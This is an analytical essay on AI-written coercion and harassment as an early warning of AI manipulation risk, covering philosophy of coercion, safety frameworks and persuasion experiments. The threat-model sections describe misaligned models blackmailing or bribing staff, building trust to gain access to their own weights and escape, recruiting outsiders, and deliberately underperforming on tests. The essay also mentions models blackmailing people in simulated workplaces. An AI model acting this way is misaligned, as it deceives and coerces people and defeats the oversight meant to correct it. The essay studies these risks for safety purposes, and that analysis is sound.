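# AI-written harassment and coercion as an early warning of manipulation risk

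## Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and harassment told apart

AI-written harassment and coercion consists of messages that a language model helps to write and that threaten, distress or pressure a particular person. Criminals use such messages for extortion and fraud, and groups with ties to governments use them against critics. The messages do enough harm to deserve study for their own sake, but they might also warn of far more dangerous manipulation later. Some researchers fear that future AI systems could manipulate people skillfully enough, or on a large enough scale, to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can measure that danger directly before it arrives. Today's abusive and coercive messages would count as an early warning if they appeared before the danger did, and more often when it was coming than when it was not.

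Whether AI-written harassment and coercion give early warning of manipulation depends on what today's messages have in common with later manipulation, and everyday language is a poor guide to this. One email can contain both a lie and a threat, but they affect the reader differently, and a model that is good at lying is not necessarily good at threatening.

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Part of this later training teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as one for a blackmail letter. These refusals are one of several safeguards against harmful use, along with filters and account monitoring. An evaluation tests a model under stated conditions. In some evaluations, called benchmarks, researchers give the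 model fixed questions or staged conversations and score its replies. In others, the model talks to human volunteers, and researchers measure what the volunteers then believe or do. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) that a benchmark cannot show whether a model manipulates anyone successfully, because success requires a person who changes their mind.

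### Reasoning and options

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Many writers use the word more narrowly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence, its broadest term, into persuasion, coercion and exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances). It defines persuasion as influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. The wider sense is more useful for sorting messages because it includes blackmail letters, which are attempts to change what someone does by writing to them.

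Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting a bias. El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; it does so by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts; and it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation. A message that contains no lies can still manipulate someone by playing on guilt or fear.

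Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most proposals into three rough families. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, typically because the influence is hidden. But people generally notice nagging and guilt trips, and still call them manipulative. Others treat manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. This describes Iago's treatment of Othello well but fits peer pressure poorly, since teenagers who urge a friend to smoke may conceal nothing. Still others describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their stock example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced.

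The pressure account puts manipulation and coercion on one scale and makes the difference a matter of degree. Joseph Raz treated it as a difference in kind. In a passage that Noggle quotes, he wrote that "manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options"; instead, it damages the way the person reaches a decision. A rough test is to imagine that the target knew all the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. The message is coercive if she would still have good reason to give in, and manipulative if it would no longer sway her.

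Raz's distinction does not classify every case clearly. In emotional blackmail, for example, a man tells a friend that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants. He has taken away her option of doing as she pleases and keeping the friendship, yet most people would call this manipulation. Noggle remarks that it tampers with her psychology at least as directly as some deceptions do. The most natural reading is that he is making a real but small threat.

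Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make their other options worse. (It can also take the form of physical force, as Maximilian Kiener notes in his encyclopedia article *Coercion*, but text cannot push anyone to the floor.) Most modern discussion starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified form that Scott Anderson gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held that a person P coerces another person Q if and only if six conditions hold:

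1. P aims to keep Q from choosing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

In a blackmail case, A is keeping one's money. The fourth condition concerns what Q believes and does not require that P could carry out the threat, so it can be met even when the blackmailer is bluffing.

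Under Nozick's fifth condition, a threat that its target defies is only attempted coercion. Most philosophers agree, but Anderson, in the current version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, sees a drawback in that whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the target's mood that day. He mentions a proposal to reserve "coercion" for completed cases and use "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt. Researchers who study language models need this distinction because they can identify coercive messages without knowing whether the messages coerced anyone.

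Threats also need to be told apart from offers, because a blackmailer can present a demand as a service, such as deleting an intimate picture for a fee. Nozick compared a proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. Normally nobody publishes a stranger's intimate pictures, so a person who declines the blackmailer's proposal ends up worse off than normal, which makes it a threat. But "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating in return for a favour. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if it is what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, and so counted it as a threat. The same reasoning applies to a harasser who has abused someone daily for months and now proposes to stop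 for a price.

Philosophers disagree about whether a threat must be wrongful to count as coercion, and Kiener sets out both sides. Some say it must, because they want to explain why coercion undermines consent and lessens blame. Others point to a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot, which looks like coercion and may be entirely proper. The morally neutral sense is better for measuring what models write, because a tester can count conditional threats without first judging whether each one is wrong. Allen Wood argued in 2014, in a passage quoted by Noggle, that words like "coercion" and "manipulation" are more useful when they refer to objective facts about a situation.

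Harassment, intimidation and sextortion are kinds of conduct, and each can use more than one of these mechanisms. Harassment is repeated hostile contact or publication that distresses its target, with or without a demand. Intimidation is communication meant to make someone afraid to speak or act. Sextortion is demanding money, images or acts under threat of releasing sexual images, real or faked. Leverage is whatever makes a threat credible and its consequences serious for the target, such as an image, stolen data or a relative the threatener can reach.

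### Five cases

*A chatbot argues for a policy with true facts.* This is rational persuasion, at least if the facts are relevant and fairly selected. Noggle observes that a speaker can manipulate even with accurate information by choosing what to present, and El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list of persuasive techniques. They also give an example of how real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation, in which a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. Whoever labels such a conversation has to look at the whole of it, because true statements can still be part of manipulation.

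*A false lover asks for money.* This is clearly manipulation. The victim believes that a particular person exists, loves her and needs help, and none of this is true. Her options have not changed, since she can keep her money and be no worse off. If she learned the facts, the appeal would fail. The case changes slightly if the lover says he will leave unless she pays, because that has the form of emotional blackmail. But there is no real relationship for him to end, so the threat relies on the same deception as the rest of his messages.

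A blackmailer who threatens to publish a real image of his victim is coercing her, and he may not be deceiving her at all. She can understand her position perfectly and still conclude that paying is the least bad option. Better information would not free her, because she lacks an acceptable alternative. The blackmailer took that away when he obtained the image and the means to spread it. A fabricated sexual image can serve him just as well if he has it and its release would hurt her, since he can carry out the threat to publish it. He may, however, deceive her by promising to delete the image after she pays, a promise she usually has no way to check.

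A blackmailer writes as if he has an image, but he is bluffing. His message can be identical to one from a blackmailer who does have an image, and it meets all of Nozick's conditions for coercion if the victim believes it and pays. Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that someone who bluffs is still using the technique of coercion. According to the ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026), Nozick also concluded that a successful bluff coerces a person who was free all along, since the bluffer had no means of following through. The bluff is therefore coercive in form but works by manipulation, because the victim only believes that her options have narrowed, and learning that there is no image would release her.

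Anderson would not treat a bluff as just another lie. *On the Immorality of Threatening* compares it with a false warning. Suppose one man falsely tells a woman that a third party is going to attack her, and another falsely tells her that he will attack her himself. Both men lie and frighten her, but the second may have committed assault. Anderson likens the difference to that between theft by fraud and theft by robbery. He argues that a threat relies on power. It becomes believable because the threatener shows the means to do harm or resembles people who have carried out such threats before. On this view, a threat changes what its target can practically do, as well as what she believes.

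This is a persuasive account of why bluffing is wrong. It also shows why bluffs work, since every blackmailer who does publish an image makes the next bluff easier to believe. But a bluffer needs more skill with words than a blackmailer who has a real image and can prove it by attaching a copy, however clumsy the message. The bluffer has to convince the victim through the writing alone, and a language model can do that writing. Among coercive messages, those without real leverage are therefore the best evidence of a model's skill at deceiving people.

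Anderson's conditions for a credible threat suggest a limit on this. One is that people do not casually make and ignore threats of the same sort, or that the threatener can set his apart from the casual ones. This condition is harder to meet when threats take little effort to write. If everyone receives the same bluff every week, people will learn to delete it, and the bluffer will have to make his stand out.

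Coercion and manipulation are easy to confuse in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues define them separately but list threats among their "manipulative strategies", next to gaslighting and scapegoating. That classification fits a bluff but not blackmail with a real image, because the victim may be reasoning without any error. A researcher who scored models against such a list would be adding together skill at deceiving people and mere willingness to write a threat.

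*Senders flood a target with insults but make no demand.* This is harassment. The senders are not trying to prevent any action A, so Nozick's account does not apply, and the insults need not change any belief. They may not even be persuasion, because the senders may want only to hurt. If the senders hope that the target will stop writing or leave public life, the flood becomes intimidation, and it comes close to coercion when everyone concerned understands that silence would end it. Anderson notes that threats can also be unconditional, and that such threats can amount to assault or menacing. A model needs very little insight into a person to produce abuse of this kind, so this case is the weakest of the five as evidence about manipulation.

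### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Claims that a model "can manipulate people" conflate three quantities. Capability is what a model can do when someone seriously tries to elicit the behavior. Propensity is how often it behaves in a given way under stated conditions. Efficacy is how much its messages change what real people believe or do.

Take the bluffing blackmailer again. To measure capability, testers might work with a version of the model that has no safeguards, coax the most convincing bluff they can out of it, and ask fraud investigators to judge the result. To measure propensity, they might give the ordinary public version a thousand requests of the sort that criminals send and count how many it fulfils. Efficacy is a fact about recipients: how many more of them pay than would have paid after an ordinary form letter making the same claim. (Nobody could run that last test ethically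 on unsuspecting people, so researchers have to rely on milder experiments or on records of real crimes.)

Capability, propensity and efficacy can change independently. Training a model to refuse blackmail requests lowers its propensity but may leave its capability unchanged. A model that complies every time has a high propensity even if its letters are weak. Efficacy also depends on factors outside the model, including who receives the message and what leverage lies behind it. When a blackmailer attaches a real image, a high rate of payment is weak evidence that the writing was effective. A fair test of efficacy therefore compares the message with another that has the same leverage.

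Researchers can measure propensity, such as how often a model plays on guilt, without deciding whether the model intends anything. This is especially useful for studying machines because philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whatever makes users do more of what its owner wants. It may settle on tricks that everyone would call manipulative if a human designer used them, though no one chose them as tricks. Some philosophers deny that this is manipulation. Others call it manipulation in a looser sense, or define manipulation as influence exerted without care for whether it gives people good reasons.

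### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

A message can do harm through the way it influences someone, or through what the person goes on to believe or do. El-Sayed and colleagues call these process harm and outcome harm. Either can occur without the other. In an example Noggle discusses, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, but many people would still say that the friend wronged her to some degree and should have found an honest way to help. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example of outcome harm alone, an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder. On their account, manipulation always causes some process harm, and rational persuasion causes none.

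They developed the distinction for persuasion and largely set coercion aside, because in 2024 they judged that the coercive capabilities of AI systems were still mostly hypothetical. The distinction also applies fairly easily to threats and abuse. A woman who refuses to pay a blackmailer, and whose picture is never published, has still spent weeks in fear. In the flood of insults, nearly all the harm comes from receiving them, and a measure of changed beliefs or behaviour would record almost nothing. Laws still often depend on outcomes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, for example, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

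Process harm has a practical advantage as an early warning because testers can observe it before a model's release by reading what the model writes. El-Sayed and colleagues add that manipulative processes are likely to produce harmful outcomes, since people tend to choose less well when someone has interfered with their reasoning. If that held reliably, a count of manipulative tactics could serve as a proxy for the damage a model would do among real users. Akbulut and colleagues tested this reasonable expectation at Google DeepMind and found that how often a model used such tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

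## The manipulation that catastrophic threat models describe

Whether today's threats and abuse can warn of catastrophic manipulation depends on what that manipulation would require. Researchers work this out with threat models, step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about. Very little of what these threat models describe could be done with a single persuasive message. In some, people use a language model to sway a population or seize power. In others, a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend, manipulates the staff who oversee it, or recruits and pressures outsiders to act on its behalf.

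### People who use a model to gain power

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at large numbers of people or at the few who make high-stakes decisions. A plan to manipulate a population looks quite different from a plan to manipulate a few decision-makers.

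To manipulate a population, a government or political group first obtains a capable model that has no safeguards or whose safeguards it can bypass. It sets up many accounts that pose as ordinary people and uses the model to write their posts and tailor their replies to each person who answers. The campaign alters an outcome by getting enough people to change their vote, stay at home or stop trusting their institutions. The group then uses its new power to weaken courts, newspapers and elections, so that nobody can undo the result by persuading people back. This last step makes the result a catastrophe rather than just an unfair election, and it depends more on soldiers and officials than on the model.

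A group that targets decision-makers needs to manipulate far fewer people. To carry out a coup, it might need several commanders to join and the rest to hesitate for a day. It could feed a general false reports about what other units are doing, or spend months befriending an adviser. But such targets have staff, training and good reason to be suspicious, and any one target can expose the plot by reporting the approach.

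Some early steps of the mass campaign already happen. Anthropic (2026) included influence operations in its list of model misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reported that the company outlined nine cases, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions, in which groups created hundreds of realistic social media accounts and used them to amplify one political view. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they do not show how common such campaigns are. They also do not show that the posts changed any reader's mind.

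Anthropic has also tested whether a model can run a whole influence campaign by itself. According to hugobowne's summary, *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier models but needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage a network of fake personas. The fully trained version completed almost none of the tasks because it refused both scenarios at the start, so this result is evidence about its propensity, not its capability. Anthropic has since built stronger models, so these limits may have changed.

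### A model that manipulates its overseers

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this danger. A model might pick up an unintended goal in training and keep it, either because training never selected against it or because the model learned to hide it. Whatever the goal, restrictions on the model are likely to get in the way, so the model has a reason to escape them. One way to escape is to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server where it can run unsupervised. Dassanayake and colleagues focus on models used inside the company that built them, because they expect companies to use new models internally first and because employees there can grant access the model lacks.

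A quick attack might use blackmail. The model might obtain compromising information about an employee from things the employee confided over many conversations, or by piecing together public information. It would then demand wider system privileges, support in an internal decision or a copy of the weights. It might instead offer a bribe, since a few ambitious people may be willing to compromise security for an enormous personal reward. Or it might convince an employee that the model has morally important interests and that the restrictions on it are wrong. That employee would help because she believed she was preventing an injustice.

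The slow attack is harder to spot. A model assigned to safety research builds a reputation for useful work, then asks for broader access to speed up the research. When researchers hesitate, it points to its record and the harm delay could do. It learns from past conversations what persuades each person, and gradually builds an informal network of supporters who think they are advancing safety. Eventually someone lets it work directly on its own weights, supposedly to look for weaknesses. Once it has copied or altered them, it could spread across the internet, gather resources and pursue cyberattacks or biological weapons. Manipulation lets the model escape, but these later steps require other kinds of abilities.

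Dassanayake and colleagues use "manipulation" broadly, to cover incentives, persuasion and deception. They count both bribes and threats as incentives, so even blackmail with a real secret is a manipulation attack in their scheme.

They expect misaligned models to attempt such attacks partly because people are often the weakest part of a secure system. This argument is somewhat weaker now, because a model that can break into computers has less need to manipulate people to gain access. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Still, hacking cannot make a team stop caring about a precaution, and Dassanayake and colleagues point out that a company can patch a technical flaw far more easily than it can reverse a drift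 in its employees' values.

They also give reasons to think that attacks would succeed. A model can work on many employees at once without tiring, and its training data probably include manuals on how intelligence services recruit agents. Commercial pressure gives it an excuse for urging haste, the work is so technical that few colleagues can check a false claim, and skewed advice can look exactly like help. These advantages would help a skilled manipulator, but they don't show that models are skilled, and Dassanayake and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2025 could carry out an advanced attack. Models have blackmailed people in simulated workplaces, but this is better evidence that they are willing to manipulate people than that they are good at it.

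The success rate an attack needs depends heavily on what happens when an attempt fails. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a company could call a model unable to manipulate its staff if it were 99 percent confident that the model succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time on each test task. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because an employee who notices one can raise the alarm. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, prompts a report with probability *r* and otherwise changes nothing, and that the first report ends the campaign. The chance of success before then is *p*/(*p* + *r*). If *p* is 0.1 percent and *r* is 10 percent, that chance is only about 1 percent. Halving the chance of a report would raise it to about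 2 percent, the same effect as doubling the chance that each attempt succeeds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers governments and other organisations that rely heavily on a model. The model might use its access to manipulate their decisions or distort the results of safety research, making a later catastrophe more likely. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk of such sabotage to be "very low but not negligible", with most of the analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the sabotage described in the report, such as planting flaws in code, requires no conversation, so a model could be dangerous in this way even if it were poor at manipulating people.

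### A model that recruits outsiders

A model that has escaped its developer, or that has unsupervised use of email and payments, may still need people for physical tasks it cannot do, such as signing a lease in person or carrying a parcel into a laboratory. It would have to find people who can do them, recruit them with money, a cause, companionship or threats, and start by asking for a small favour. It could then use that favour as leverage for a larger one, because the recruit would have something to hide. The model would also have to keep its recruits from telling anyone.

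Its great advantage over a model confined to one company is that it can approach millions of strangers and drop all who resist. If one person in 100,000 would agree to a request, ten million approaches would yield a hundred recruits, even though almost everyone refused. Most recruits would not need to know whom they were working for, and deceiving them would not require unusual skill. Any competent fraudster could convince a courier that he is delivering ordinary supplies.

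Recruiting outsiders therefore requires the least persuasion of the routes and is the most similar to existing crime. However, people who are easy to recruit can seldom do much damage. A hundred couriers could not run a weapons programme, and someone with rare skills or access is likely to ask more questions. Approaching millions of people would also attract attention, making it harder for the model to stay hidden.

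### What the routes require

Together, these accounts call for six abilities.

1. *Sustaining trust over weeks.* The research assistant has to stay useful and consistent until staff stop questioning its requests. A model that changes a stranger's opinion in ten minutes has not shown that it can do this.
2. *Moving informed and suspicious targets.* A security engineer knows that she is talking to a model and that models can deceive. Generals have advisers. Neither resembles a volunteer in an experiment who has no reason for distrust.
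3. *Hiding a goal.* A propagandist mainly has to hide who runs the accounts. A model inside a company has to conceal what it wants from colleagues, monitoring systems and testers, in every conversation it has.
4. *Obtaining one specific costly act.* Copying a model's weights or joining a coup can cost a person her career or her life, whereas giving a different answer on a survey costs nothing. Goodwill is not enough either. If the model needs a password, an employee who likes it but keeps the password to herself is no use to it.
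5. *Adapting to resistance.* People object, stall and ask friends for advice. The manipulator has to work out what lies behind an objection and change its approach without contradicting itself.
6. *Coordinating many conversations.* Mass influence requires thousands of them. Inside a company, separate copies of a model might have to tell different employees compatible stories, perhaps without any shared memory.

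Each route depends on some of the six more than others. A mass campaign relies on coordination but doesn't require large sacrifices from its targets, since voters give up little by voting differently. A recruiter who can move on to another stranger has less need to overcome resistance. Manipulating overseers is the most demanding route, because the targets are few, forewarned and in contact with one another.

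Dassanayake and colleagues break the requirements down into more basic abilities, namely situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). In mid-2025 they judged leading models weak at long-term planning and at subtle emotional dynamics. Their judgement about planning dated quickly. By February 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours. Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another, so a model that read people well but planned badly might still manipulate them in short conversations.

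These abilities are hard to test because a misaligned model that knows it is being tested may deliberately do badly. Dassanayake and colleagues note that a model that fooled its testers about its skill at deception would be using that skill to do so. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it would be on a test of, say, chemistry.

Sending a flood of insults takes almost none of the six abilities, except perhaps some coordination, but a blackmailer who is bluffing needs several of them to keep a sceptical victim paying for weeks.

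### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond if a model becomes dangerous enough. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, includes a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. Google calls the level exploratory and the research behind it nascent. The level covers only misuse by people. Google has separate levels for the danger that a model will undermine human control, including one for stealth and situational awareness.

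Google argues against very costly security to protect the weights of such a model from theft, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. It recommends the same degree of security for models that reach its critical levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so Google is not ranking manipulation below those risks here. The argument works well for mass persuasion, because journalists, platforms and rival campaigns have time to respond. It is much weaker for a coup, or for the manipulation of an employee who needs only one afternoon to copy a file.

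The April version also introduced "tracked" levels, for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. Google set them for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not for manipulation or cyberattacks, though it may add more. A tracked level for manipulation would be a natural place to record lesser harms such as large-scale extortion. In its "early warning evaluations", Google estimates how close a model is to a dangerous level by testing it against specific threat scenarios, not by examining the everyday abuse that the model makes possible.

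OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, each rated from low to critical. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on particular risks, and OpenAI removed persuasion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that many of the challenges need solutions at a "systemic or societal level", such as state laws on labelling the origin of AI content, and that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

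OpenAI's explanation covers propaganda but barely addresses the manipulation of staff. Labeling content as AI-generated does not help a researcher who already knows she is talking to a model.

Manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but it gives a three-tier scale only to each of the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring could catch customers who run influence campaigns, but it can't provide a warning before release. OpenAI also classes extortion as loss of control when a model carries it out by itself. The same threatening letter would therefore count towards a different risk depending on whether a person or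 the model decided to send it.

The European code goes further by requiring developers to define measurable capability tiers for each of its four specified risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. These must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers may use other criteria for some risks that do not suit tiers, but not for these four. OpenAI describes its governance framework as a public summary, so the full version sent to regulators may contain tiers that the summary lacks. The code's definition of manipulation mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, but not threats.

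The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None covers people who use a model to persuade others. The policy addresses manipulation under misalignment, where a developer might need evidence that its models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate users. However, Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. When Anthropic proposed rules for AI developers, it prioritized biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

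OpenAI and Anthropic have both addressed manipulation by users in documents written to satisfy regulators, but omitted it from the documents that set their own priorities. They may consider it less severe than the other dangers, or they may not know how to measure it.

### Whether superhuman persuasion is possible

Some of these choices stem from a disagreement about how persuasive a model could ever become. Superhuman persuasion would mean changing minds or behaviour far more effectively than the best human persuaders could with the same access and time.

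There are good reasons to doubt that models will become far more persuasive than people. A model's superiority in mathematics does not imply superiority in persuasion, because persuasion, unlike the correctness of a proof, depends on the other person, who can end the conversation, ask a friend or not care. People's choices also depend on interests, loyalties and habits that no message can easily change. If even the best possible message would move only a few readers, models will approach that limit and then stop improving. The trials that Dassanayake and colleagues reviewed are compatible with such a limit, since models matched or beat human persuaders but not by a wide margin. In politics, every side will also have access to models, and their efforts may largely cancel out.

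The usual reply is that a limit on how far one message can persuade a stranger is weak evidence about months of contact with someone the model knows well. People have talked others into handing over their life savings, betraying their countries and dying for a cult. A model only as persuasive as those people could keep up thousands of such relationships at once. Dassanayake and colleagues likewise rest much of their case on advantages, such as tirelessness and detailed knowledge of the target, that would amplify human-level techniques. Mowshowitz, who was not convinced by OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion, does not expect the harms of persuasion to stay mundane and reversible.

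However, the human record is weaker evidence of the power of manipulation than it looks. Only a tiny minority of would-be cult leaders and fraudsters succeed, and some of the most damaging spies needed no persuading. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who betrayed many of the agency's Soviet sources, walked into the Soviet embassy and offered his services. Such cases show that people will commit catastrophic acts, but not that a skilled manipulator can get a chosen person to commit one.

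These doubts apply most to mass persuasion, where a campaign has to persuade many ordinary people who also hear from its opponents. They apply less to recruiting outsiders, which requires only that a few willing people exist and that the model can find them. Manipulating overseers falls in between, because the model can choose among perhaps a few thousand employees rather than millions of strangers. A study of average persuasiveness would therefore be most informative about mass persuasion and least informative about recruitment, which depends on how the most susceptible people respond.

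Even a model with no superhuman abilities could surprise its developers. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that advanced manipulation may appear abruptly in larger models, without clear signs beforehand. If they are right, measuring earlier models would give little warning. But the studies of persuasion they cite mostly found improvement with scale, and they base their case for a sudden jump on how other abilities have developed. Whether manipulation develops gradually enough to allow early warning is still an open empirical question.

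## What personalisation adds to a message

Manipulators usually do better when they know something about their target, and language models make such knowledge very easy to use. Dassanayake and colleagues list detailed knowledge of employees as an advantage of a misaligned model, and a fraudster can give a model whatever a web search finds about a victim. How much the knowledge helps depends on the kind of personalisation.

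A model can tailor a message in four ways. It can write for a demographic group, using facts such as age, gender and politics. It can write for a psychological profile, an estimate of someone's personality or values. It can use facts about a particular person, such as her job, her colleagues or a decision she faces. In a conversation, it can also adapt to her replies, which requires no information in advance.

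To measure what tailoring adds, researchers have to compare a tailored message with an untailored one from the same writer on the same subject. If they compare it with a human's message or with no message, the result also reflects the model's other strengths, such as fluent writing and broad knowledge. Some of the most widely quoted findings rest on this second kind of comparison.

### Groups and personalities

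In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 in short online debates. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than when they debated a human who lacked the facts. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 21.9 percent higher than with a human, a difference too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance. Having the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

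The 81.2 percent figure therefore combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and of giving GPT-4 the facts. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the effect of the facts, an increase in the odds of about 49 percent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported this increase as statistically significant, but withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase, so the tailoring may have helped a great deal or not at all. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still mistakenly cited the 81.2 percent as the gain from personalisation.

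Other experiments with demographic tailoring found little effect. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that tailoring political messages to readers' demographics did not make them more persuasive. However, they tested only one model with one style of prompt, and they expected later work to find some benefit. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

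*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports by far the largest test of personalisation. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and their opinions were measured on a 100-point scale. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and a written explanation of it. Others had extra training that also used nine demographic and political facts about each person. Conversations without tailoring moved opinions by 8.5 points compared with a control group. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. The confidence interval, from 0.22 to 0.64, excludes both zero and any large effect. This is stronger evidence against big gains than a null result for age and gender would be, because a persuader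 would most want to know a person's own reasons for an opinion.

Tailoring by group may do slightly more for small donations. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans social media posts from six cancer charities and let them give away a ten-cent bonus. Human writers and a model had tailored some of the posts to one of 24 groups, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts aimed at the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642 people, the average tailored post received 13.7 percent of the bonus and the average generic post 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The model's posts were the same in both experiments, so the different results cannot be due to the model getting better at tailoring.

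The best-known evidence for psychological tailoring is a set of experiments that Matz and colleagues published in 2024. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes the experiments as matching AI-written advertisements, political appeals and health messages to readers' personality traits or political ideology. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the matched messages were significantly more persuasive than untailored AI appeals, which is the right comparison for measuring what tailoring adds. But Caffier and colleagues point out that several favourable studies of tailoring found that readers rated the messages as more persuasive, and ratings can mislead. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave.

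### Adapting to replies

Conversation adds more than a profile does. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction. A nine-minute conversation also contains far more argument than a 200-word message, so the gain Hackenburg and colleagues found may come mostly from quantity rather than from the model adjusting to the person.

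A later experiment supports the explanation from quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. Coaching the debaters reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the model write at human length and speed. The restricted model could still read and respond to each reply, and it kept people talking for as many turns as before, which suggests it was about as good as a skilled human at this sort of adaptation.

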